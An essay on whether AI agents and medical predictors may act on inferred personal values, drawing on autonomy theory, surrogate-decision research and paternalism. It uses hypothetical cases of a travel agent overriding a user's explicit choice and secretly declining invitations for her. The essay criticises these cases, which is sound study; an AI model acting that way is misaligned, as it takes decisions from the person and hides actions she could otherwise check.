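People often act on inferences about what others want. A friend who knows you are vegetarian orders you the lentils while you park the car, and a good assistant turns down breakfast meetings for someone who hates mornings. Enoch mentions the philosopher Tom Dougherty's suggestion that we may gently touch a sleeping train passenger to wake them at the last stop, because they would presumably agree. It would be odd to say that these people violate anyone's autonomy.

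Such examples involve small matters, and the person can usually object or undo the result. A friend who always knows what you want for lunch still has no right to sign a lease for you. Everyday practice therefore supports acting on inferred values when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to notice, but it is little guide to whether an agent may change someone's pension.

Another argument is that requiring explicit instructions would favour people who are good at giving them. An agent that acted only on such instructions would repeatedly fail people who forget some of their goals, as the business students did, or who struggle to put them into words. It would not give them much sovereignty either, because someone who forgets to mention layovers has not decided to accept a terrible one.

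Enoch makes a similar point about a composer who seems to have written a wrong note. Correcting it may respect her sovereignty as well as her deeper aims, because she never decided on the mistake. Giving her the last word can therefore require some interpretation. But if she is in the room and insists that the note is right, we can only try to persuade her if we want to respect her sovereignty. Changing the score anyway might still be true to her deeper aims, but it would not respect her sovereignty.

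This argument strongly supports making inferences but gives less support for acting on them without checking. An agent that infers which room a hotel guest wants and shows it to her helps without deciding for her. Acting without checking is easier to defend when the person has agreed to it, when asking would be more trouble than the decision is worth, or when nobody can ask.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work offers a deeper defence of acting on inferred values. In 1971 he argued that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. He is not free, because that desire moves him anyway. If autonomy means acting on desires one identifies with, an outsider can help a person achieve it. An agent that blocks gambling sites for someone who hates his gambling may bring his life closer to the one he wants than an agent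 that infers his values from his clicks. Frankfurt's *The Reasons of Love* (2004) argues that people cannot simply decide what to care about, which suggests that an observer could discover it.

But Frankfurt also thought it mattered how a person's will came to match the will he wants. Lecture notes from Pomona College quote him as saying that a person can feel a lack of freedom on realising that this match is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". Frankfurt was writing about what moves a person to act, not about an assistant's bookings, but his remark makes it hard to argue from his theory that a person governs their own life whenever someone else arranges the right outcome.

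It is also unclear what an agent should look for. The philosopher Gary Watson asked why a desire about a desire should represent the person any more than the desire it is about, since people could always have a further desire about that one too. Frankfurt had said that a "decisive commitment" ends the series, which Watson called arbitrary. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt admitted this notion had been "terribly obscure". If identifying with a desire requires a commitment, an agent can't detect that identification before the person has made the commitment.

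Holton (2009), in *Identification*, interprets Frankfurt as saying that identifying with a desire is only accepting it, and notes that we can do this without endorsing the desire. For example, someone might accept his laziness as his own while thinking it a fault. On this reading, an agent that served everything he identified with would help him stay lazy.

### Making up one's mind and being observed

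In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran points out that someone who says "I don't know what I want" may have a definite desire they haven't recognised, or may still be working out what is worth wanting. In the first case they have a theoretical question, which a discovery would answer, and in the second a deliberative question, which only a decision or commitment can answer. An observer with enough evidence could answer the theoretical question for them, but not the deliberative one.

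Moran describes a man who concludes that he wants to put off a trip to Isfahan until he can stay longer than a week. His desire depends on his reasons, so if he learned that a week was plenty, he would want to go. An agent that had recorded "does not want to visit Isfahan" as a fact about him would have missed this. De Font-Reaulx's proposal to record how people's values depend on one another would help the agent track such changes. But Moran's further point is that the man is making up his mind, not predicting what he will want once he has considered his reasons.

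Moran uses a coin toss to show what goes wrong when someone treats their own decision as evidence. A person tosses a coin to decide whether to take a job, gets heads, which means taking it, and tosses again "to make sure". The second toss can't confirm anything, because the first provided no information about whether to take the job. The first toss could settle the question only because the person had committed to abide by it. If they no longer feel bound by it, they should think about the job instead of tossing again.

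The same could happen with an inference. Suppose an agent tells the traveller that all the evidence indicates she wants to leave her job. This might help her notice how unhappy she has been. But if she asks the agent to run the analysis again to be sure, she is treating her future as a fact to look up. Greater confidence in the prediction would not give her a reason to leave.

It can also be alienating when other people treat our words as evidence. Moran describes a therapist who hears what a client says about his grandmother's death as a symptom to interpret rather than as a statement of how he feels. This can be helpful for one painful subject. But if everyone treated all his words this way, even his protests would be taken as more evidence, and he would lose the authority to make up his mind and have that count. Expert knowledge of his real attitudes could not make up for this loss. Moran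 thinks this authority may come mainly from the fact that what people think is up to them, rather than from their knowing their own minds best.

An agent that gives a person's considered decision a weight of, say, 0.3 alongside their browsing history treats them much as this therapist would. This might make its predictions about them more accurate, but on Moran's view it would still be mistaking a decision for a piece of evidence.

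Moran's argument has limits, some of which he states himself. In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, Moran (2004) says that most beliefs and other attitudes do not come from explicit deliberation, and that taking an outsider's view of oneself is not always evasive. Someone asked to take on a burdensome task may responsibly consider an earlier failure before promising anything. The traveller could want her agent to tell her that she always regrets 6 a.m. flights. The philosopher Lucy O'Brien finds it unclear how, on Moran's account, people come to know their own minds by making them up. His argument is therefore strongest where someone has considered a question and reached an answer, and applies least to tastes nobody deliberates over, such as a liking for aisle seats.

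### A Kantian proposal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that AI systems should learn people's objectives while remaining uncertain about them, which would give the systems a reason to ask before acting. In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) welcomes the uncertainty but objects to treating those objectives as preferences to satisfy. Immanuel Kant held that people can act out of respect for moral law as well as from inclination, and that this capacity is the foundation of their rights. Wright argues that machines should model people as agents who set their own ends in this way.

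The proposal's main example is a patient who refuses a treatment because they fear the pain, even though they know the treatment would serve their overall good. Wright worries that an AI system built to satisfy preferences would conclude that the patient "really" wants the treatment and force or manipulate them into having it. If the patient had strong preferences against manipulation, the system might instead treat them like a child who won't take her medicine. A Kantian system would assume that the patient wants to be happy and needs the treatment for that, but not that they have chosen it. It would respect the refusal first and then help the patient with their fear.

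Wright correctly distinguishes wanting an end from choosing the means to it, and an agent that ignores this distinction can justify almost any intervention. But Wright's criticism of preference models goes too far in claiming that the economic account could explain the refusal only as a mistake that better information would correct. Economists also model people who know what is best in the long run but give in to immediate impulses, and a system could give negative weight to the patient's dread of pain.

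The proposal also leaves the hardest part open, because a Kantian system would still have to infer which ends someone had set and separate their values from their errors. Modelling someone as a free agent doesn't guarantee that the system will follow what they say, either, since it could predict their free choice and act on the prediction. In Wright's example, the rule that the refusal comes first protects the patient, and designers could add that rule to a system that models preferences.

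### Three test cases

The two parts of autonomy give different verdicts when an inference and a person's say come apart.

| Case | Does she have the last word? | Are the values her own? |
|---|---|---|
| She rejects a correct inference, and the agent acts on it anyway | No | Yes |
| She accepts a wrong inference | Yes, if she understood what she was accepting | No |
| The agent acts on a correct inference, and she never learns of it | No, unless she gave permission beforehand | Yes |

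The agent infers from years of messages that the traveller cares more about time with her sister than about work, and suggests arriving three days before the wedding. She says no because she has too much to do. Suppose the agent is right, and she is giving in to a demanding boss in a way she dislikes. The agent should still book the later flight out of respect for her sovereignty, since the journey is hers to decide and she has decided. If non-alienation were all that mattered, the agent would have a good case for booking the earlier one.

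Non-alienation does give it a reason to say something first, such as reminding her that she regretted rushing the last family visit. Enoch discusses a more extreme case, in which a Christian Scientist who is awake loses her nerve and asks for the transfusion. He thinks doctors clearly should give it to her, even though this goes against her deepest commitments, but he allows that the value of saving her life may explain this verdict just as well as sovereignty does. The flight case avoids this problem because nobody's life depends on it. Whether serious danger could justify overruling her is a question about paternalism.

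Moran's distinction adds another reason to follow her answer. She may have weighed the matter and concluded that work comes first this time. If so, the inference was correct but is now out of date. An observer would find it hard to tell whether she had reached that conclusion or lost her nerve.

Suppose an agent wrongly infers, from years when a user had little money, that she "values affordability over comfort". She reads this in the agent's summary and clicks "Accept", and the agent then books her a cheap flight with a night on an airport floor. If she understood that the agent would choose flights this way, it acted within her permission and did not violate her sovereignty. But her life now follows a value that isn't hers, which is a failure of non-alienation.

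Often she will not have understood, which also puts her sovereignty in doubt. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) starts from the idea that consent is extremely important and often suspect. The choice-blindness experiments give one reason for suspicion, since people often fail to challenge false records of their own choices.

Her acceptance could also make the summary true. If she thinks about her savings and resolves to put price first from now on, she has adopted the value, and the agent may act on it. But she may only think "I suppose that's what I'm like", and so accept a finding about herself without deciding anything. An agent encourages this response when it asks "Is this description accurate?" If it instead asks her to decide, with a question like "Do you want me to put price ahead of comfort?", she is more likely to consider whether she does.

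An old school friend invites the traveller to a reunion. She has declined the last six, so the agent politely declines for her and never tells her. The agent is right that she would have said no. Her life still matches her values, so on Frankfurt's theory she has little to complain about, except that she did not bring about the match herself.

Enoch borrows a comparison from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. A colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Even if you predicted the answer correctly and returned the book before anyone noticed, you could still wrong the colleague by not asking. Sovereignty explains both the colleague's complaint and the traveller's. The traveller also lost the chance to decide differently, because she might have accepted the seventh invitation if she had considered it. She would have no complaint if she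 had told the agent to turn down reunions, or if the message had been junk mail of a kind she had asked it to delete.

Concealment is worse when the hidden act goes against a deep commitment. Enoch thinks it would be much worse to hide a transfusion from the Christian Scientist than from the patient who fears needles, even if both would be upset to find out. Non-alienation explains that difference. By the same reasoning, an agent that secretly donated to a cause the traveller opposed would wrong her more than one that secretly declined a party invitation.

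Even someone who doubts that sovereignty matters in itself has a reason to want the traveller's agent to tell her what it has done. Such a sceptic could say that the reunion case seems wrong only because people who act without asking are so often mistaken. On this view, sovereignty is a safeguard for non-alienation, and an agent that was always right would not need it. Enoch leaves open whether one of the two values rests on the other. Either way, the traveller's agent is not always right, and when it hides what it has done, it loses its best chance of discovering its mistakes.

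Enoch thinks sovereignty applies differently when patients are unconscious, so doctors may have to rely on what a patient would have wanted. But the traveller was awake, and the agent could have sent her a message.

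## What has medicine learned from deciding for people who cannot speak for themselves?

If the traveller has a stroke on the way to Washington and cannot speak, nobody can send her a message, but someone still has to decide whether doctors should keep her on a ventilator. Hospitals face such decisions every day. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that when a key medical decision is due, a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make it.

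Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order for making these decisions. Doctors first look for instructions the patient gave earlier, ideally in an advance directive, a document that says what treatment she would want. If there are none, or they don't fit the situation, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides as the patient would have, which is called substituted judgment. If nobody knows enough about her for that, the surrogate chooses what would benefit her most.

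In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) split substituted judgment into the question of what the patient would have chosen if she could choose now and the moral claim that the surrogate should choose the same thing. Researchers have spent decades testing how well people answer the question.

### How well relatives predict

Researchers test surrogates' predictions with patients who can still answer, because an unconscious patient cannot confirm them. They ask the patients what they would want in an imagined situation, such as a coma after a major stroke, and ask their surrogates to guess the answer. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler report that surrogates were right about 68% of the time in the 16 such studies they reviewed in 2006, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients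 and surrogates. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than the next of kin whom the law would appoint, and discussing treatment beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate.

A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found that surrogates were about as accurate, with a median of 71%, but it gives more reason to think that conversation helps. In one of the studies it reviewed, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In another, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about their values.

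These percentages can make surrogates look better than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and their surrogates predicted the answers:

| | Patient wants the drug | Patient does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts yes | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicts no | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right 96% of the time, but almost everyone wanted the drug. If they had handed out the same number of yeses and noes at random, they would have been right 95% of the time. Statisticians allow for this with a measure called kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

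kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is 0.18. Of the five patients who did not want the drug, only one had a surrogate who knew this. Substituted judgment matters most for patients like these, because doctors would have given the drug to everyone else anyway.

Surrogates may make these errors partly because people assume others are like them. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and predict their partner's. Participants predicted that their partner would decide much as they would. Other surrogates may not be trying to predict the patient's choice at all. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates,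 mainly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that about 30% of patients unpredictably change their preferences about end-of-life care. No surrogate, human or machine, can therefore predict every patient's preferences correctly.

### Predicting from people like the patient

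Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a statistical rule could predict patients' wishes as well as surrogates do. They derived one rule for all Americans from opinion surveys. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. In scenarios from the earlier studies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

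Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. The researchers also had some leeway because many scenarios described a patient's chances only in words like "unlikely", which they had to class as good or bad. Even so, a rule that used no information about the individual was as accurate as people who knew the patient well.

Annette Rid and David Wendler turned this idea into a formal proposal in 2014, called the Patient Preference Predictor. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, researchers would survey a large number of people about their age, religion, education, health, attitudes and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the estimate. It could inform a conversation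 between doctors and relatives, determine the treatment unless a relative objected, or determine the treatment unless there was a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values.

Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues built the first version that uses machine learning. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), they used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, a second used information that a hospital would probably have on record, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. To test the models, the researchers split the participants into five groups and predicted each group's answers with a model trained on the other four.

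The best model was 70.6% accurate, and all three did better than the participants' own partners. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, 65.2% of 1,469 older Swiss adults from the same survey programme wanted resuscitation. If the prototype's participants were similar, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right about 65% of the time, and the best model, with all its data, was only about five points more accurate.

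Only 9.3% of participants in the same study knew roughly how likely a 70-year-old is to survive resuscitation outside a hospital, and those who overestimated the chances were more likely to want to be resuscitated. A model trained on such answers would learn to predict choices that some people would have made differently if they had known the odds.

### A model of one patient

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed predicting a patient's wishes by further training a language model on her emails, blog posts, health records and past treatment decisions, so that its answers would resemble hers. Doctors could then ask this "digital psychological twin" what she would want. She could also prepare while she was well by answering questions about imagined illnesses.

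Earp and his colleagues have not yet finished and tested such a system. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites the Swiss prototype and an experiment in which a language model used interviews to predict people's attitudes and values with "about 85%" accuracy. The paper describes this as close to how consistently people answer the same questions two weeks apart.

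That experiment comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life and opinions. The researchers gave the transcript to a language model, told it to imitate the person, and compared its answers with the person's answers to 177 questions from a long-running social survey. The person also answered the questions again two weeks later. The 85% is a ratio:

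(how often the model matched the person) / (how often the person matched their own earlier answers) = 68.85% / 81.25% ≈ 85%

The model gave the same answer as the person 69% of the time. The 85% figure is a ratio that adjusts for people's inconsistency. The 69% is not directly comparable with the Swiss prototype's 70.6%, because the survey questions had 3.7 possible answers on average and random guessing would have been right only 27% of the time. When the model had only a person's age, gender, race and politics, the ratio was 71%, so the interview added about 14 points.

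None of this was about medical treatment. The same participants also played games in which they could share or keep real money. In a later version of the study, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues found that no simulation based on interviews or surveys predicted these choices better than assuming everyone would make the average choice. People's views on public policy may therefore be much easier to predict than what they will do when something is at stake.

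### The wrong kind of reason

Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics in that condition, they think this is strong evidence that he would too. Critics of this approach, the Patient Preference Predictor, reply that even a correct prediction rests on the wrong kind of reason. It draws on facts such as his doctorate rather than on reasons he might have for refusing, such as a dread of years of dependence.

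Earp and colleagues answer that a surrogate often needs to know only whether a patient would want treatment. For example, it helps to know that a grandfather would not want to be kept alive in a coma with less than a 25% chance of recovery, even if nobody understands why. They also doubt that relatives usually know a patient's reasons, since relatives are so often wrong about what patients want.

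This is a good answer to the question in substituted judgment. A statistic can be evidence of what someone wants without being a reason he would give, just as a smoker's age helps predict whether he will quit. The answer does less to support the moral claim, since doctors who act on the statistic treat the patient as a typical member of a group he may not resemble.

A patient who agrees in advance to the use of a preference predictor has less to complain about. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want doctors to use a predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide. Another 15.2% were against it, and an accurate prediction would not answer their objection. Experienced surrogates seem to like the idea too, provided that they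 keep control. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022), 21 of the 26 surrogates interviewed were in favour.

### Can a prediction respect autonomy that someone has lost?

Training a model on the patient's own writing is meant to answer the objection to predicting from group data. But Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that even a perfect personal prediction could not respect the autonomy of someone who can no longer decide, because respecting autonomy requires more than delivering the right treatment.

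*Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs an argument that acting on a patient's presumed values is not enough to respect her autonomy. Suppose a doctor reasonably believes that a competent patient would prefer to receive a placebo without knowing it. If acting on her presumed values were enough, the doctor could give it to her secretly, but this would be deception.

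Earp and colleagues reply that a competent patient's choice comes first, and the secret placebo takes that choice away. An unconscious patient has no current choice to take away, so the surrogate should turn to her earlier instructions and then to her values. They think respect for autonomy comes in degrees. If respecting autonomy required explicit consent at the time, they argue, it would also rule out following advance directives, broad consent to research on donated tissue, and emergency treatment for unconscious people.

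The reply defeats the placebo argument, because a patient's presumed values can matter when she cannot choose, even if they do not matter in the same way when she can. The other examples are less convincing. Someone who signs a directive or donates tissue has decided something, even if she could not foresee every use of it. Doctors can justify most emergency treatment by the patient's interests, without appealing to her autonomy.

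Funer and Hempeler distinguish making a decision from giving evidence about it. They quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". The traveller refuses a ventilator by signing a form that says so, whereas her letter telling her sister that a neighbour's last months were horrible is only evidence of what she might refuse. In Enoch's terms, a prediction based on the letter may help her avoid alienation from her values, but she has not exercised her sovereignty.

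This distinction applies to relatives as well as machines. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, points out that if autonomy means sovereignty, a relative's guess does as little for it as a computer's. Annoni's argument therefore challenges the usual justification for all substituted judgment. He does not rule out using predictors in hospitals, because they might still honour a patient's unique identity or ease the burden on her relatives.

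The disagreement matters most when a prediction conflicts with other considerations. Doctors must respect a competent patient's refusal even if they think it foolish. If a prediction had the same authority, a 70% chance that an unconscious patient would refuse a ventilator might oblige doctors to let her die. If the prediction is only evidence about her values, they can weigh it against the chance that it is wrong and the fact that she could never correct the mistake if they let her die.

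### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient's emails and messages contain evidence that bears on the decision, doctors and relatives would do better to read it themselves than to use a personalised predictor. Training a model on a message strips out who she was writing to, when she wrote it and whether she was joking. If there is no such evidence, the model will still produce a plausible answer in her style, based on patterns it learned from other people. For example, it might have learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. The prediction would then rest on group statistics, but a distressed family might think it came from her.

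Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would find relevant passages in the patient's records and show them word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would decide what the passages meant.

The 2026 reply by Earp and colleagues appeared a month before Marchegiani's article, so it does not answer her directly, but parts of it bear on her argument. Earp and colleagues suggest that a model's predictions could come with reasons, such as an email in which a man called John, saddened that a friend's father could not communicate after a stroke, said he would never want to be kept alive like that. The email would be valuable evidence, but Marchegiani's search tool would find it too.

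Much of the evidence about people lies between her two cases. In the later version of their study, Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who says she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Similarly, a patient may never have mentioned ventilators but have written for years about nursing her mother. Relatives using the search tool would have to work out what this implies, and they are wrong roughly a third of the time. The predictor would leave that inference to a model, and nobody could be sure how the model made it.

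Marchegiani doubts that the interview study supports the predictor. She overstates the model's accuracy by reading the study's main result as meaning that the model inferred 84% of preferences correctly. Her stronger point is that the model was given the whole transcript, whereas the proposed predictor would have to be trained on years of messages, which she expects to work less well.

An experiment could settle much of this. Patients who can still answer would record what they want, and their relatives would try to predict it with no help, with passages from the search tool, or with a model's prediction. Even if relatives did best with the model's prediction, the model would still need to be able to answer "I don't know", as Marchegiani argues, because the interviews apparently contained no relevant evidence for about half of the survey questions.

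### Children

Wilkinson and colleagues extend preference prediction to children. They begin with the case of Hannah, a 12-year-old whose leukaemia treatment caused heart failure. She will probably die within months without a transplant, but she refuses one, wants to go home, and says she won't change her mind.

Hannah has never been autonomous, so a predictor can't reconstruct what she would have decided when she was. Wilkinson and colleagues ask whether it could instead predict what she will think later. They see little use for this with infants, whose parents and doctors should go by the child's interests, or with teenagers who can decide for themselves. They see the most promise for children in between, who understand a good deal but not enough to decide alone. If Hannah would almost certainly come to regret refusing, that is a reason to overrule her, but if she would continue to endorse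 her refusal, that is a reason to respect it. Doctors would also have to consider how well she understands the choice and whether treating her would require restraint. Some philosophers object that people "have a right to be wrong", so later regret shouldn't count against a well-considered decision.

The decision also helps shape the person who will later judge it. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that some predicted preferences may be self-reinforcing or self-defeating. If Hannah has the transplant and survives, she may well be glad, but if she refuses and dies, no older Hannah will exist to regret or approve of her refusal. A model that included only futures in which she could give an opinion would therefore favour treatment almost automatically. The problem is different for a 15-year-old who wants cosmetic surgery, because he might grow used to either face and be content with whichever decision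 his parents made.

The story is based on Hannah Jones, a British girl who later accepted a transplant. At 18 she said, "I'm glad I changed my mind at the time I did". A good predictor might have foreseen this. But she was glad that she had changed her own mind, and she could not have done so if doctors had used the prediction to operate against her will.

### Adults who have never put their wishes into words

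Some adults with severe lifelong disabilities have never been able to state their wishes either. Doctors and courts have traditionally made decisions based on these adults' best interests, as with infants. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, challenged this by requiring countries to recognise disabled people's legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In 2014, the convention's monitoring committee set out a "best interpretation" standard to replace best interests. It applies when nobody can determine what an adult wants even after significant efforts.

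Unlike substituted judgment, this standard applies even to people who have never had capacity, and it gives central weight to what the person seems to want now. That weight can also matter for people who once had capacity. A woman with dementia may have written years ago that she would refuse antibiotics, but now seem to enjoy every day. The UN standard gives her present enjoyment much more weight than substituted judgment does, which favours the document.

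Suppose a man who has never spoken pulls his arm away whenever a nurse brings a needle. He may be refusing the treatment, or he may want to feel better but be afraid of the needle. Under the standard, his carers must find the best interpretation, but it gives them no way to choose between two that fit equally well. They have to assume something about what counts as a fear and what counts as a wish, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect. Carers who think the treatment is good for him will be inclined to see fear, so a judgment about his best interests can be presented as an interpretation of his wishes. Skowron's idea of interpretation as an ordinary practice between people offers some protection, because the man can respond. His carers could try a numbing cream and see whether he still pulls away.

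The predictors designed for other patients would be little help to him, because he has written no emails and the people who answer surveys about treatment, unlike him, can say what they want. A machine might do better by studying his behaviour. It could go through months of recordings and find, for instance, that he hums before visits from his brother but not before visits from anyone else. His carers could check this. If the machine turned his humming into sentences, such as "I want to see my brother", they would need to know whether those sentences expressed what he meant or were the machine's invention.

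### Who is writing the message?

Families and teachers of people who could not speak have faced this question before. Facilitated communication spread through schools and care homes in the early 1990s. A helper supported a disabled person's hand or arm while the person pointed at letters on a keyboard. People who had never shown any sign that they could read seemed to produce fluent sentences and poems. Some messages accused relatives of sexual abuse. The helpers insisted they were only steadying the hand.

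In 1993, Douglas Wheeler and colleagues published a test of 12 people at an autism centre in New York State and nine of their helpers. The disabled person saw a picture of a familiar object and typed its name with the helper's support. The helper saw the same picture, a different one or none, and did not know what the other person saw. If the disabled person was choosing the words, they should have named their own picture every time, but they never typed the right name unless the helper had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, the typed word sometimes named the one that only the helper had seen. Other controlled tests produced similar results.

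The helpers were guiding the person's hand without realising it, much as people move the pointer on a Ouija board. Many of them knew the person well and were wrongly certain that the words came from that person. Defenders of the method said that being tested made people anxious, or that they had trouble finding the right word. Those problems could explain a wrong answer, but not how someone could name a picture they had not seen.

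The test worked because it separated what the disabled person knew from what the helper knew. When both saw a cup, the word "cup" could have come from either. Similarly, when a model predicts that a patient would want a clot-dissolving drug, the prediction may not reflect anything particular to her, because the model would predict the same for nearly everyone. To find out whether its predictions reflect patients' own preferences, we need cases in which the patient's answer differs from the one the model would give without any information about her.

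Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, had worried that a personalised model might fall back on the views most common in its original training data. Park and colleagues tested for something like this with 200 of their participants. They compared each simulation with the person it represented and with a generic simulation that had no information about anyone:

| What the simulation had to go on | Matched the generic simulation | Matched the person |
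|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 75% | 61% |
| Interview and survey answers | 64% | 73% |

The model mostly gave its own default answers when it had only demographic facts, but richer information moved its answers away from those defaults and closer to the person's own. This is encouraging, although the survey answers resembled the test questions much more closely than old emails would resemble a question about ventilators.

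A stricter test would use mismatched information, as the test with mismatched pictures did. Researchers could give a predictor one patient's writings together with another patient's age, religion and diagnosis, and see which the prediction matched. For the man who cannot speak, a carer could offer him a bath, which he hates, while a camera recorded only his face and hands. The machine would then have to report his reaction from the recording, falsely labelled as his response to the offer of a walk in the garden, which he loves. If he pulled away from the bath and the machine reported that he was looking forward to his walk, its report would be based on the label rather than on his reaction.

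## Is inferring values a form of paternalism or nudging?

Doctors infer an unconscious patient's values because they can't ask her. The traveller's agent could usually ask, so if it acts on an inference instead, the traveller may accuse it of paternalism, of treating her like a child. Philosophers disagree about what paternalism is.

### Following, filling in and overriding

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin proposes three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another by doing something, or by failing to do it, if:

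1. this interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
2. the other person has not consented to it; and
3. the person acting does so only because they believe it will improve the other's welfare, or promote their interests, values or good.

An act can be paternalistic even if nobody objects, because people who don't know what someone is doing to them have not consented to it. The conditions for paternalism also cover acts that promote a person's own values, so an agent can act paternalistically even when it is right about what those values are.

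Seana Shiffrin gave a broader account in 2000. On her view, it is paternalistic to substitute your judgment for another adult's, on a matter that is properly theirs to control, because you think your judgment is better. This can be paternalistic even if you don't restrict their liberty or act for their benefit.

The two accounts agree about some of the things an agent might do and differ about others:

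| What the agent does | Dworkin's conditions | Shiffrin's account |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller asks for the cheapest ticket, and it buys that ticket | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic |
| She asks for any ticket under $1,500, and it picks one with a short layover because she seems to dislike waiting | Not paternalistic if she left the choice to the agent | Not paternalistic if she left the choice to the agent |
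| She picks a ticket with a night on an airport floor, and it buys a different one because she seems to value sleep | Paternalistic | Paternalistic |
| It leaves overnight layovers off her list because she tends to regret them, though she could find them elsewhere | Unclear | Paternalistic |

The last row is unclear for Dworkin because the agent may not have interfered with her liberty. Dworkin discusses a father who leaves one child's share of his money to a sibling to look after, because he doubts that the child can manage it. The child had no legal claim to the money, so the father doesn't seem to have restricted anyone's liberty. Shiffrin's account applies more easily, because someone else's judgment has replaced the child's.

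Filling a gap is the most common case, since almost every instruction has gaps. It is harder to defend when the traveller would have expected to make the decision herself. If the only tickets under $1,500 leave on her mother's birthday or the day after, she probably did not hand over the choice of date by setting a price limit.

Both accounts refer to what someone believes, and it is unclear whether an agent believes anything. Its designers do have beliefs, though, so their reasons can be used in place of the agent's. If they hide flights with long layovers because they think travellers choose badly, they are being paternalistic. Hiding the same flights because a rival airline pays them a commission is self-serving, which may be worse but isn't paternalism.

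An agent that infers that the traveller hates waiting is not being paternalistic on either account, because it has not made a decision for her, though it may have invaded her privacy. The charge of paternalism applies only when the agent or its designers act on the inference.

Once she has picked a ticket, she has judged what her values favour, and the agent replaces that judgment with its own calculation, even if it acts on her values. If she hadn't considered the matter, it would be reasonable to say that an agent acting on her values isn't replacing her judgment. *Internal and External Paternalism* counts an interference for someone's own good as paternalistic if it is against their will, without their consent, or contrary or indifferent to their values. Any one of these is enough, so matching her values doesn't make up for ignoring her decision.

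### Correcting means and correcting ends

Paternalism is easier to defend when it helps people achieve their own ends. In Dworkin's terms, a weak paternalist would interfere only with means that are likely to defeat a person's own ends. A strong paternalist would also interfere with ends that seem mistaken or irrational. Both would stop a man from jumping out of a window if he believes he will float to the ground. If he wants to jump because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous, only the strong paternalist would stop him.

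An agent that notices the traveller has forgotten the date line is correcting her means, but if it books her three extra days with her sister on the grounds that family ought to matter more to her than work, it is correcting her ends.

This distinction is much less secure when the ends are inferred, because whoever interferes also decides what the ends are and can present almost any interference as a correction of means. Dworkin's example is a motorcyclist who prefers the wind in his hair to greater safety. If an agent infers from his insurance policies that he values safety above everything else, it will classify riding without a helmet as a mistake about means. If that inference is wrong, the agent will override his ends while its designers believe they are only helping him reach them.

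Some disagreements are about risk, and these don't fit clearly under means or ends. Davies describes cases in which we accept someone's goal and agree that she has chosen the best way to reach it, but think the risk of failure is too great. For example, the traveller might book a 40-minute connection because nothing else will get her to the dinner before the wedding. If she knows she has a 30% chance of missing the connection and spending the night in Dallas, an agent that moves her to a later flight is disagreeing with her about how much risk the dinner is worth, not correcting a factual mistake.

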